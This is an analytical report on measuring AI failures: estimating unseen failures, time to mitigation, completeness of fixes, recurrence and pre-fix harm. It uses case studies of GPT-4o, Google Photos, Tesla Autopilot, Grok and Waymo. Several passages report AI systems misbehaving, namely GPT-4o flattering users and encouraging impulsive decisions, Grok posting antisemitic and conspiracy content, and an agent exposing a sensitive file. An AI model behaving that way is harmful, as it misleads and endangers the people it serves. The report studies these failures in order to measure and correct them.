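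The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. This version gives (61 × 41 ÷ 13) − 1, or about 191, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 118 to 265.

That interval allows only for chance. The calculation assumes that a failure mode on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. Incident databases that draw on the same news coverage violate this assumption. Suppose there are 200 failure modes, 50 newsworthy and 150 obscure. Source A lists 40 of the newsworthy ones and 20 of the obscure ones, and source B lists 30 and 10. Even if the lists are independent within each group, they will share about 25 failure modes instead of 12. The estimated total falls to about 95, which leaves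 only about 20 unseen when the true number is 125.

Dependence can also inflate the estimated total. If the editors of one list skip failures that the other already covers, the overlap might drop to 6, which would double the estimate to 400. Missed matches have the same effect, and an analyst who overlooked three of the 12 in the example would estimate 267 failures. Differences between databases can make matches harder to identify. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The two define an incident slightly differently, and the OECD monitor often splits one incident across several entries.

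*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on AI agent logs where the true number of actions was known. When the logs lost records in related ways that the statistical model left out, the estimates could be badly wrong with no sign of it in the output. With a third source, an analyst can model the dependence between each pair, but must still make an assumption about all three together that the data cannot test. For news-based databases, the estimated total is best treated as a rough minimum, and only after careful matching of records.

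### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Developers also want to know how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. Good–Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, offers an answer from a random sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper on why chatbots invent facts, gives the rule, which for failures becomes:

*chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ failures in the sample*

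If a developer samples 1,000 failures at random and 50 kinds appear exactly once, the next failure has about a 5 per cent chance of being a new kind. Kinds that appear only once are rare, and a sample with many rare kinds has probably missed others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also cites a guaranteed limit on the error in this estimate. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 16 percentage points for a sample of 1,000, which is too wide to be useful, and 1.6 points for a sample of 100,000.

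The 5 per cent is a probability, not the number of unseen kinds. To estimate that number, ecologists use a lower bound devised by the statistician Anne Chao, which also needs the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If there are 25 of those, at least 50² ÷ (2 × 25) = 50 kinds remain unseen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends Good–Turing reasoning to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered, but too rarely for anyone to rely on its behaviour.

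*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Good–Turing problem for a developer deciding when to stop testing. After every session, its method updates an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. An ordinary confidence limit is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance, so a developer who keeps checking it and stops at a favourable moment can underestimate the risk. The new limit remains valid whenever the developer stops.

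They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. An AI judge described the failures, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. At first, about 15 per cent of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this figure had fallen below 10 per cent. New kinds of failure kept appearing in this dataset after thousands of sessions, which counts against the idea that most kinds surface early. The strength of this evidence depends on how narrow the categories are, because narrower categories make more failures look new.

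The guarantee also depends on recognising a failure when it happens. Li and colleagues allow for a cheap but imperfect AI judge, as long as every real failure has some chance of being checked against the correct answer. One version of their method cut the number of checked sessions from 3,045 to 896 but needed 8,943 sessions in total. Without these checks, a judge could miss the same kind of failure every time, which would make the limit too low.

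The method also assumes a fixed pattern of use, or one that differs from the test sample in a known way, but after release users find new uses and developers replace their models. It ignores how harmful each failure is, though a failure too rare to appear in testing may still do great damage. Li and colleagues conclude that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if a single failure can do unlimited damage.

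### What no correction can recover

All these methods work from recorded failures, so they cannot account for a kind of failure that nobody had any chance of recording. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants, none of them can tell, and nobody compares the decisions. Every incident list will omit the failure, so estimates based on the overlap between lists will miss it. A Good–Turing estimate will miss it too, because each rejection looks like a normal result.

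Some dates also can't be recovered. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days and finds a fault on day 200, it may never learn whether the fault began on day 1 or day 169. The latency could then be anywhere from 31 to 199 days, and no statistical model can narrow that range without outside evidence.

Someone has to look for such failures before anyone complains, for example by choosing a random sample of systems at release and checking them on a fixed schedule. Searching old records can also work if the records survive, as it did in the Medicare case.

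## Time to mitigation and what counts as a complete fix

Once a developer knows about a failure, it can stop the harm, repair the system, or do one and then the other. Companies call all of these a fix, although stopping the harm and repairing the system can happen weeks apart and leave very different amounts of the failure in place.

The timeline of a failure mode separates containment, the fix that removes the cause, and the verified fix. A workaround often comes between containment and the fix, and lets people keep using the system while the cause is still there.

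In the bank example, staff blocked questions about fees three days after onset, released a corrected version after ten days and tested it after 17. Suppose they had also introduced a workaround on day five, reopening the topic and telling the assistant to answer every fee question with a link to the current price list. The bank could then quote three, five, ten or 17 days. The time to mitigation is three days, because the harm stopped then. The longer intervals need their own names, such as time to fix and time to verified fix.

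Computer security teams already separate these steps. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, apply the same scheme to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of their examples, an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. Their system makes the agent delete the copy (containment) and check that no other sensitive files are exposed (recovery). The agent then writes a rule that blocks similar plans in future, a step they call eradication. They report success rates above 90 per cent for detection, remediation and eradication across three types of agent. But this eradication is a workaround by the definitions above, though possibly a very good one, because the model has not changed and could make the same plan again if someone deleted the rule.

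### What a developer can do

The times in this table are rough and start when the developer decides to act.

| Means | Time to take effect | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Hours to about a day for an online service | Any faults in the earlier version, and the process that produced the bad update |
| Changed instructions (the standing text a model receives before each conversation) | Minutes to hours | The model's underlying tendency, which may show again in unusual conversations or in products with other instructions |
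| Output filter | Hours to weeks, depending on whether a suitable filter exists | A model that still produces the bad output, some of which the filter will miss |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Older versions still in use, and possibly new faults from the new training |
| Withdrawing a feature | Minutes to hours | The underlying model, and any other product that uses it |
| Recall | Weeks to months for software, often longer for parts | Copies that nobody has updated, and any cause that the remedy does not address |

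Most of these methods require the developer to control the system. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can change it for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters. The developer can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded or force a filter onto them.

### A measure of completeness

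Correction completeness depends on depth, coverage and verification. Depth is whether the fix removes the cause or only a symptom. Coverage is how much of the system's use the fix reaches, across users, versions and copies. Verification is who tested the fix, and how. Depth and coverage together determine how much of the failure remains:

*residual ratio = sum over all versions in use of (share of use × failure rate after the fix) ÷ failure rate before the fix*

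A ratio of 0 means the failure is gone, and a ratio of 1 means nothing has improved. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 20 of every 1,000 answers about medicines. The developer retrains it, but some business customers stay on the old version and other people run copies they downloaded earlier.

| Version | Share of use | Failures per 1,000 answers before | Failures per 1,000 answers after |
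|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's updated service | 70% | 20 | 2 |
| Old version kept by business customers | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Downloaded copies | 10% | 20 | 20 |

*residual ratio = (0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 20) ÷ 20 = 7.4 ÷ 20 = 0.37*

The developer can truthfully say that retraining removed 90 per cent of the failures in its service, but 37 per cent of the original problem remains. A perfect retrained model would lower the ratio only to 0.30. Moving the business customers to the imperfect new version would lower it to 0.19, so extending the fix to more users would help more here than improving the fix itself. As long as the downloaded copies stay in use, the ratio cannot fall below 0.10.

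If the versions had different initial failure rates, the denominator should be the average of those rates, weighted by the same shares of use. The shares should stay fixed, because otherwise a developer could appear to have repaired a fault when users had only stopped using the faulty product.

Failure rates also have to be estimated from tests, and small tests are weak evidence. If a tester asks the updated chatbot 300 questions about medicines and sees no dangerous answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The original rate was 2 per cent, so half the problem might remain. To show that the fix removed at least 90 per cent of the problem, the tester would need to ask about 1,500 questions with no failures.

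The choice of questions matters as much as their number. A developer that retests only the questions that exposed the failure may be measuring how well it blocked those words. An outside tester who writes new questions is more likely to find out whether the cause is still there.

### GPT-4o: a fast rollback of a narrow failure

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic* describes the complaints on social media and Sam Altman's response.

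| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update | 0 |
| 25 April | The update reaches all users | 1 |
| 26–27 April | Users post screenshots of ChatGPT praising bad ideas, and Altman acknowledges the problem | 2–3 |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's instructions | 3 |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours | 4–5 |
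| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer postmortem | 8 |

Time to mitigation was three days if the changed instructions sharply reduced the harm. OpenAI wrote that the instructions were meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" but gave no measurement of their effect. Counting to the end of the rollback gives five days. Both figures may be too low, because OpenAI had already tested the update on a small number of users and did not publish the dates of that test.

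OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised changes to training, instructions and testing. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but compared the longer postmortem to a good report on a service outage. The postmortem explained that the update had added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

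OpenAI also disclosed that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before release. It released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and the trial users seemed to like it. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, and the company said it would add some that do. Neither postmortem compares the rate of sycophancy before and after the rollback, so neither verifies the fix.

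Later tests suggest that the rollback ended the April surge but left much of the ordinary sycophancy. In August 2025, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests, that sycophancy was 69 per cent lower among free users and 75 per cent lower among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. These preliminary, self-reported figures correspond to residual ratios of 0.31 and 0.25 for people who moved to GPT-5. Some paying users did not move, because OpenAI soon restored their access to GPT-4o after they objected to losing it.

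Myra Cheng and other outside researchers reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models showed the same tendency, endorsing users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Whether OpenAI fixed its failure in five days therefore depends on how broadly one defines the failure. The excess flattery from one update was gone by then, but ChatGPT still tended to flatter its users.

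### Google Photos: a block that became permanent

On 28 June 2015, a month after Google launched its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter showing that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". A Google engineer apologised the same day, and within days the company stopped the app from using the label.

*When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (Tom Simonite, *Wired*, January 2018) reports a test of the fix. Simonite loaded 40,000 images, including many of animals, into Google Photos. The app could find pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked those terms. Other Google products, including an image-recognition service for businesses, could still label gorillas.

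Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* repeated the check with 44 images in May 2023, and the app still could not find a gorilla. Google told them that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

The block covered every user of the app and brought the rate of this insult to zero, so the residual ratio for the symptom is the best possible. But because the block would hide the mistake, an outsider who searches the app today cannot tell whether the model still confuses Black people with apes or whether Google has since solved the problem and kept the block as a precaution.

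### Tesla Autopilot: wide coverage, unknown effect

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023, about 28 months after the investigation began, Tesla filed a recall of all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. The company said Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

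Tesla's remedy was a software update that monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. On two models, the warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen. Tesla also added an optional setting that made it clearer when automatic steering had switched off.

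Coverage was high. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had dealt with 89.7 per cent of the cars by its first quarterly report, in May 2024, and 98.8 per cent by January 2026, leaving 23,728 cars.

On 25 April 2024, 135 days after the recall filing, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). NHTSA explained why in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Cars that already had the update had been in 20 crashes of the kinds the agency had investigated. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six, it lost grip on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept running.

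The agency's preliminary tests also found no difference in when the warnings started between cars without the update and updated cars with the cabin camera covered. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road when they received the update, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new attention checks. It had issued separate updates for two types of crash that the agency had raised before the recall, but did not make those updates part of the recall.

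These findings cast doubt on the depth of the fix, but 20 crashes cannot show that it failed. More than 1.8 million cars had the update, and the number of crashes is hard to interpret without knowing how far those cars drove on Autopilot. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had ever predicted how many crashes each change would prevent. With the mileage, the agency could calculate something close to the residual ratio. For example, if the update had prevented 30 per cent of the relevant crashes in the cars it reached, the ratio would still be 0.70 with 98.8 per cent coverage.

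The inquiry still appears to be open. In October 2025, CBT News, which covers the car trade, described Autopilot as under investigation, and no closing decision seems to have followed. Almost three years after the recall, the time to a verified fix is therefore right-censored and is recorded as "not verified by December 2026".

A regulator can take years to close a case even when the fix seems to have worked. In July 2026 NHTSA closed its 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Tesla had issued a software update in early 2022, and reports of the problem fell from 300 when the evaluation opened to 19 in 2025 (TMTPost, *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查*, 2026). These figures are counts of reports, not failure rates, so they are weaker evidence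 than a comparison by mileage would be.

### When a crude fix is better

In an emergency, a crude fix today can often prevent more harm than a complete one next month, so people who run these systems might object to being asked for completeness. Cloud engineers routinely use crude fixes first. Ranganathan and colleagues found that only about 28 per cent of the serious incidents in Microsoft's AI service needed an urgent software change. Staff mitigated many of the others by rerouting traffic, moving work between machines or adding capacity.

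Suppose a fault causes 100 failures a day. A filter ready on day 3 would stop 80 per cent of them, and a retrained model ready on day 30 would stop them all. If the developer waits for the retrained model, users suffer 3,000 failures. If it installs the filter first and then retrains, they suffer 840. If it installs the filter and never retrains, 20 failures a day continue, and the total reaches 3,000 by day 138 and keeps growing.

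So developers should usually apply the crude fix first, but they risk stopping there. Once a filter has removed the most visible failures, complaints fall and the developer has less reason to pay for retraining. OpenAI didn't stop at the crude fix with the April update. It changed the instructions on Sunday night and started the rollback on Monday.

A permanent workaround is sometimes reasonable, as with Google's decision to keep the block. Few people need an app to find their photos of gorillas, and another mislabelling would be deeply insulting. The data should still record the block as a workaround. The time to mitigation for Google Photos was a few days, and the entry for removal of the cause should read "not shown by May 2023", almost eight years after Alciné's post.

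## Measuring whether a failure comes back

A fix can hold for a month and then fail. The recurrence rate measures how often this happens, and it depends heavily on which incidents the analyst counts as the same failure.

Suppose a developer has had twelve incidents and announced a fix after each one. If the analyst files them all under "the chatbot gave a harmful answer", there is one failure mode that came back, and the recurrence rate is 100 per cent. If the analyst instead describes each incident down to the wording of the answer, no two match and the rate is zero.

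### Grouping by harm, by cause and by fix

Grouping by harm combines incidents that did the same kind of damage. It is the easiest method for outsiders, because news reports describe damage, but it merges unrelated faults. If the bank's assistant misquotes a fee because of an old price list, and later misquotes one because it misread the type of account, the second error is not evidence of whether the first repair lasted.

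Grouping by cause avoids that, but outsiders often don't know the cause, and each cause has a cause of its own. For example, the assistant was wrong because it used an old list, and the list was old because nobody at the bank was required to update it when fees changed. The AI Incident Database supports both kinds of grouping to some extent, since Paeth and colleagues describe separate classification schemes for harms and technical failures.

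A third method is to treat two incidents as the same failure if the same fix would have prevented both. Li and colleagues suggest a version of this for testing before release, in which a failure counts as new if the existing mitigations would not address it. Taken literally, this rule would count every incident after a fix as a new failure mode rather than a recurrence, because the fix did not prevent it.

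The analyst can resolve this by judging the fix as the developer announced it, asking whether the later incident would have happened if the fix had worked as described everywhere the developer uses the system. The bank announced that its assistant now used the current fees. If that had been true of the Spanish version too, the June error would not have occurred, so the error counts as a recurrence.

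This is the best of the three rules for testing the claim, because it checks what the developer said it had fixed. But a developer can exploit it by announcing very narrow fixes. The analyst should therefore write down the scope of each fix before looking at later incidents, and also publish the recurrence rate under a narrower and a wider grouping.

### Incident variants and automatic linking

The AI Incident Database groups incidents as variants only when they match a known incident in system, cause and harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced variants in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, mainly to save editors' time. They imagined a facial recognition system at a military checkpoint that keeps misidentifying people. Editors could not keep up if they had to investigate every misidentification separately, so they would file the later ones as variants of the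 first. Variants were also meant to give the database many examples of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use in safety tests.

The current rules are stricter than the everyday sense of "the same problem". *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) recommends a looser "related incident" link if the system is unknown in either event or the mechanism differs substantially. Editors may also open a new incident when merging would hide a distinct place, actor or institutional response.

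These rules make sense for an archive, but the number of variants is a poor measure of how often a failure recurs. It may leave out faults that return in a successor model, and it can include events from before any fix, so the analyst has to get the fix date from another source.

Software can do some of the matching. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, trained language models to match news reports to incidents in the database, using 3,805 reports and 815 incidents. Their best model, given a report's title and text, ranked the correct incident in its top three 98.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 77.2 per cent with the title alone, and 58.4 per cent for a standard keyword search.

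That accuracy, however, is for matching reports of the same event, such as two articles about one warehouse accident, rather than for detecting a recurrence. The model ranks existing incidents and does not decide whether a report describes a new one. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that text similarity may overlook causal mechanisms, which analysts of recurrence most need to know. Two articles about a driverless car passing a school bus can read almost identically even when the causes were different.

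### Comparing rates before and after a fix

Once the groups are settled, the basic measure compares incidents per unit of exposure:

*rate ratio = (incidents after the fix ÷ exposure after) ÷ (incidents before the fix ÷ exposure before)*

Suppose a failure mode caused 4 incidents in 2 million uses before the fix and 1 incident in 5 million uses after it. The rate fell from 2 per million to 0.2 per million, so the residual ratio from the discussion of complete fixes is 0.1, estimated here from real incidents instead of tests.

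Five incidents are few enough that luck could explain the drop. If the fix had done nothing, each incident would have had a 5/7 chance of falling in the later period, because 5 of the 7 million uses came then. The chance that at most one of the five would do so is:

*p = (2/7)⁵ + 5 × (5/7) × (2/7)⁴ ≈ 0.026*

A useless fix would therefore produce a result this good about once in 39 tries. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since the exact 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.002 to just over 1. A single further incident in the later period would also raise p to 0.06. If the developer acted because several incidents had happened close together, the comparison overstates the fix's effect, because some such clusters occur by chance and the rate would have dropped afterwards anyway.

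If a failure does not recur in *n* uses after the fix, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from solving e^(−rate × n) = 0.05. If a failure used to occur twice per million uses, the developer needs 1.5 million uses without a recurrence to rule out the old rate, and 15 million to claim a 90 per cent reduction.

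Time to first recurrence is the interval from the declared fix to the next incident. Failure modes that have not recurred stay in the data as right-censored entries, such as "more than 200 days". The measure excludes everything after the first new incident, so a fix followed by one more incident looks the same as a fix followed by thirty.

The mean cumulative number of incidents keeps the later ones. It applies when several separate sites or customers use the repaired system, and some of them stop using it during the study:

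*mean cumulative number = sum over all incidents so far of (1 ÷ number of sites under observation when the incident happened)*

For example, ten hospitals use a repaired triage tool. One incident occurs in month 2, when all ten are under observation, and adds 0.1 to the running total of incidents per hospital. Two occur in month 5, when eight remain, and add 0.25. One occurs in month 9, when five remain, and adds 0.2. The total is 0.55 incidents per hospital. Dividing four incidents by ten hospitals would give 0.4, which is too low because half the hospitals were no longer under observation by month 9. On a graph of the running total, the line flattens if the fix is holding and keeps climbing at the same slope as before the repair if it isn't.

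### Grok: one failure mode or three?

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. It had three notorious failures in the first seven months of 2025, and xAI publicly explained each one.

On 23 February, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and said someone had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

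The third failure began late on 7 July, Pacific time. Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. The instructions were not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI did not describe this update as unauthorised.

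| Grouping rule | Failure modes | Modes that recurred | Recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, narrowly described (shielding two public figures, a racial conspiracy theory, antisemitism) | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Same fix (a working review of every change to the instructions) | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Cause, broadly described (a change to the instructions with effects that xAI did not foresee) | 1 | 1 | 100% |

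The middle row is the most defensible. A review step that nobody could bypass would probably have stopped both the February and May changes, so they count as one failure mode, which returned after 80 days. This reading is harsh in one respect, because xAI only reversed the change in February and did not announce the stronger controls until May. The July failure belongs with them only if that update also bypassed review. If someone reviewed and approved it, the May fix worked as announced but was too weak for the new problem. Grok's later trouble with sexualised images of real people would count as the same failure mode only if the mode were defined as broadly as "Grok did something harmful".

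Changes to the instructions set off these failures, so the failure rate should be measured per change rather than per answer. Three bad changes out of ten would be alarming, and three out of a thousand much less so. The monitoring team xAI promised in May should be judged separately, by how long failures last, because its job was to shorten failures rather than prevent them. In July, the harmful instructions stayed live for 16 hours.

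### Waymo and stopped school buses

Failures are easier to measure at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, because the harm is easy to define and school buses carry cameras. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives Waymo's account, traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then moved off to clear the road because the software determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. It installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles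 on 10 December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations, all from before 15 November, and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count, which reached 19 incidents by late November. Five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three incidents after 17 November, when installation was complete. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* dated one of these to 1 December, so the first recurrence came at most 14 days after installation was complete. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026),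 published on 6 January, put the count at 20, and Education Week (2026) put it at 23 later that month.

Austin had 14 incidents before 5 November, or about two per school week if they all came after mid-September. It had at least six between 17 November and late January, or about one per school week excluding holidays. The ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is roughly 0.5, with a one-sided p of 0.11, so the improvement could be due to chance. If some of the 14 happened before mid-September, the earlier rate would be lower and the apparent improvement smaller.

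In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the company's fix was adequate, as it had done for Tesla's Autopilot update. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That share doesn't show whether the fix worked, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. About nine school weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the fix's installation, and roughly 36 between then and the query. If the fix had done nothing and the amount of driving had stayed the same, about 80 per cent of the incidents would have come afterwards. If the share was 51 per cent, the weekly rate had fallen by about three-quarters. NHTSA has kept the total confidential,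 as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

The grouping problem also arises here. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

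This incident is a recurrence if failures are grouped by harm, but probably not if they are grouped by cause or fix. The November software was meant to stop cars from moving off to get out of the way, whereas in this incident a person told the car that it had no reason to wait. The causes of the other later incidents are not public, and NHTSA's query is meant to establish them.

The violations may also have had more than one cause from the start. Education Week reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The change Waymo blamed was released in August, so it cannot have caused any that happened before then. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it already thought earlier incidents were likely because the cars were driving about two million miles a week.

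Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If that is complete, it is better evidence of a repair than anything from the first winter. April to early November contains about 20 school weeks, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 citations a week, compared with about 1.7 a week for the 12 citations Waymo listed for autumn 2025. The November 2025 fix can't fully explain such a fall, since incidents continued after it, and Waymo has described further improvements only in general terms. Citations also undercount incidents, since the first event Waymo identified did not lead to one.

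### What can look like a successful fix

Developers often replace models, which can end observation before a failure has had time to return. If the developer in the first rate example retires its repaired model after 600,000 uses without an incident, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 5 per million, more than double the rate before the fix. The analyst should not record this as a success. The case should be marked as censored on the retirement date or, better, the analyst should keep looking for the same failure mode in the successor.

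Press interest can fade while the failure continues. When the incidents come from news reports, the analyst sees:

*observed ratio = true ratio × (share of incidents reported after the fix ÷ share reported before)*

If journalists report half of the incidents while the story is new and a twentieth of them a year later, a fix that did nothing will show a ratio of 0.1. The same problem affects totals for the whole industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI use is growing substantially faster than recorded incidents, but calls its incident index very noisy because it mixes actual harms with thwarted misuse and lawsuits. Part of the gap could be unreported incidents. Attention can also make a fix look worse than it is, because people watch for the failure to return after a publicised recall. School bus cameras are less prone to either bias than newspapers, provided someone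 reviews the footage the same way throughout.

Changes in use are harder to spot because they can leave total exposure unchanged. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. If Waymo had agreed, violations would have dropped sharply with no change to the software, and the company's total mileage would have barely changed. School holidays have the same effect every summer. For this failure, the right denominator is the number of times a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus, which neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published.

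Another Waymo recall shows how restricting where a system operates can make a failure look fixed. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. The remedy was still in development, according to NHTSA, so Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime. That contains the problem effectively, but months without a construction-zone incident would show only that the cars had stayed off the freeways.

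## Estimating the harm done before a fix

In the bank example, staff blocked the wrong answers after only three days, but 9,000 customers had already paid an unexpected fee. To estimate pre-fix harm, an analyst has to combine the dates of a failure with how much people used the system, how often it failed them and what each failure cost:

*harm up to day t = sum over the days from onset to day t of (exposure × failure rate per use × severity per failure)*

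Suppose 5,000 customers a day asked the assistant about fees, and 60 per cent of them then made a transfer and lost $20 each. Over three days, they would lose a total of 3 × 5,000 × 0.6 × $20 = $180,000.

The sum has to run day by day because exposure and failure rate often rise together. Suppose a system fails on 1 per cent of 1,000 requests on Monday and 5 per cent of 9,000 on Tuesday, for a total of 460 failures. Multiplying the average number of requests by the average failure rate gives 150 failures a day, or only 300 for the two days.

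### Where the terms come from

Developers usually know exposure best because their servers count requests. A few publish figures, as Anthropic did in a 2025 postmortem, but outsiders often need a substitute. For automated cars, Abraham and colleagues used the autonomous miles in California's official records. They had no measure as direct for deepfakes, so they counted the "stars" that users had given eight popular programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. Stars measure interest in a program, which is only loosely related to how many fake videos people make with it.

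Checking a random sample of uses can give an estimate of the failure rate. A larger sample reduces chance error but not disagreement about what counts as a failure.

Severity is usually the least certain term in the estimate. Distress or a damaged reputation may leave no record, unlike a financial loss. A few past cases are also a poor basis for predicting the severity of the next one when rare failures cause most of the harm.

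Because the formula multiplies its terms, the worst of them dominates the result. Suppose the analyst knows exposure to within 10 per cent, the failure rate to within a factor of 2 and severity to within a factor of 5. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

*overall factor = e^√((ln 1.1)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ 5.8*

Knowing exposure and the failure rate exactly would improve this only to 5, so an analyst with a limited budget should usually spend it on estimating severity.

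### Which total to divide by

The pre-fix harm share needs a stated denominator. The denominator could be the harm that occurred over a period, as in the bank example, or the harm that would have occurred over the same period without a fix. The two can produce very different shares.

Suppose a failure causes 100 harms a day until day 30, when the developer releases a fix that removes 90 per cent of them. Over one year, the failure causes 3,000 harms before the fix and 3,350 after it (10 a day for 335 days). The pre-fix harm is 47 per cent of the year's total of 6,350, and 8 per cent of the 36,500 harms that would have occurred without a fix.

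| Fix | Harm before the fix | Harm over the year | Pre-fix share of actual harm | Pre-fix share of no-fix harm | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30, removes nothing | 3,000 | 36,500 | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| Day 30, removes 90% | 3,000 | 6,350 | 47% | 8% | 30,150 |
| Day 30, removes everything | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100% | 8% | 33,500 |
| Day 3, removes 90% | 300 | 3,920 | 8% | 0.8% | 32,580 |

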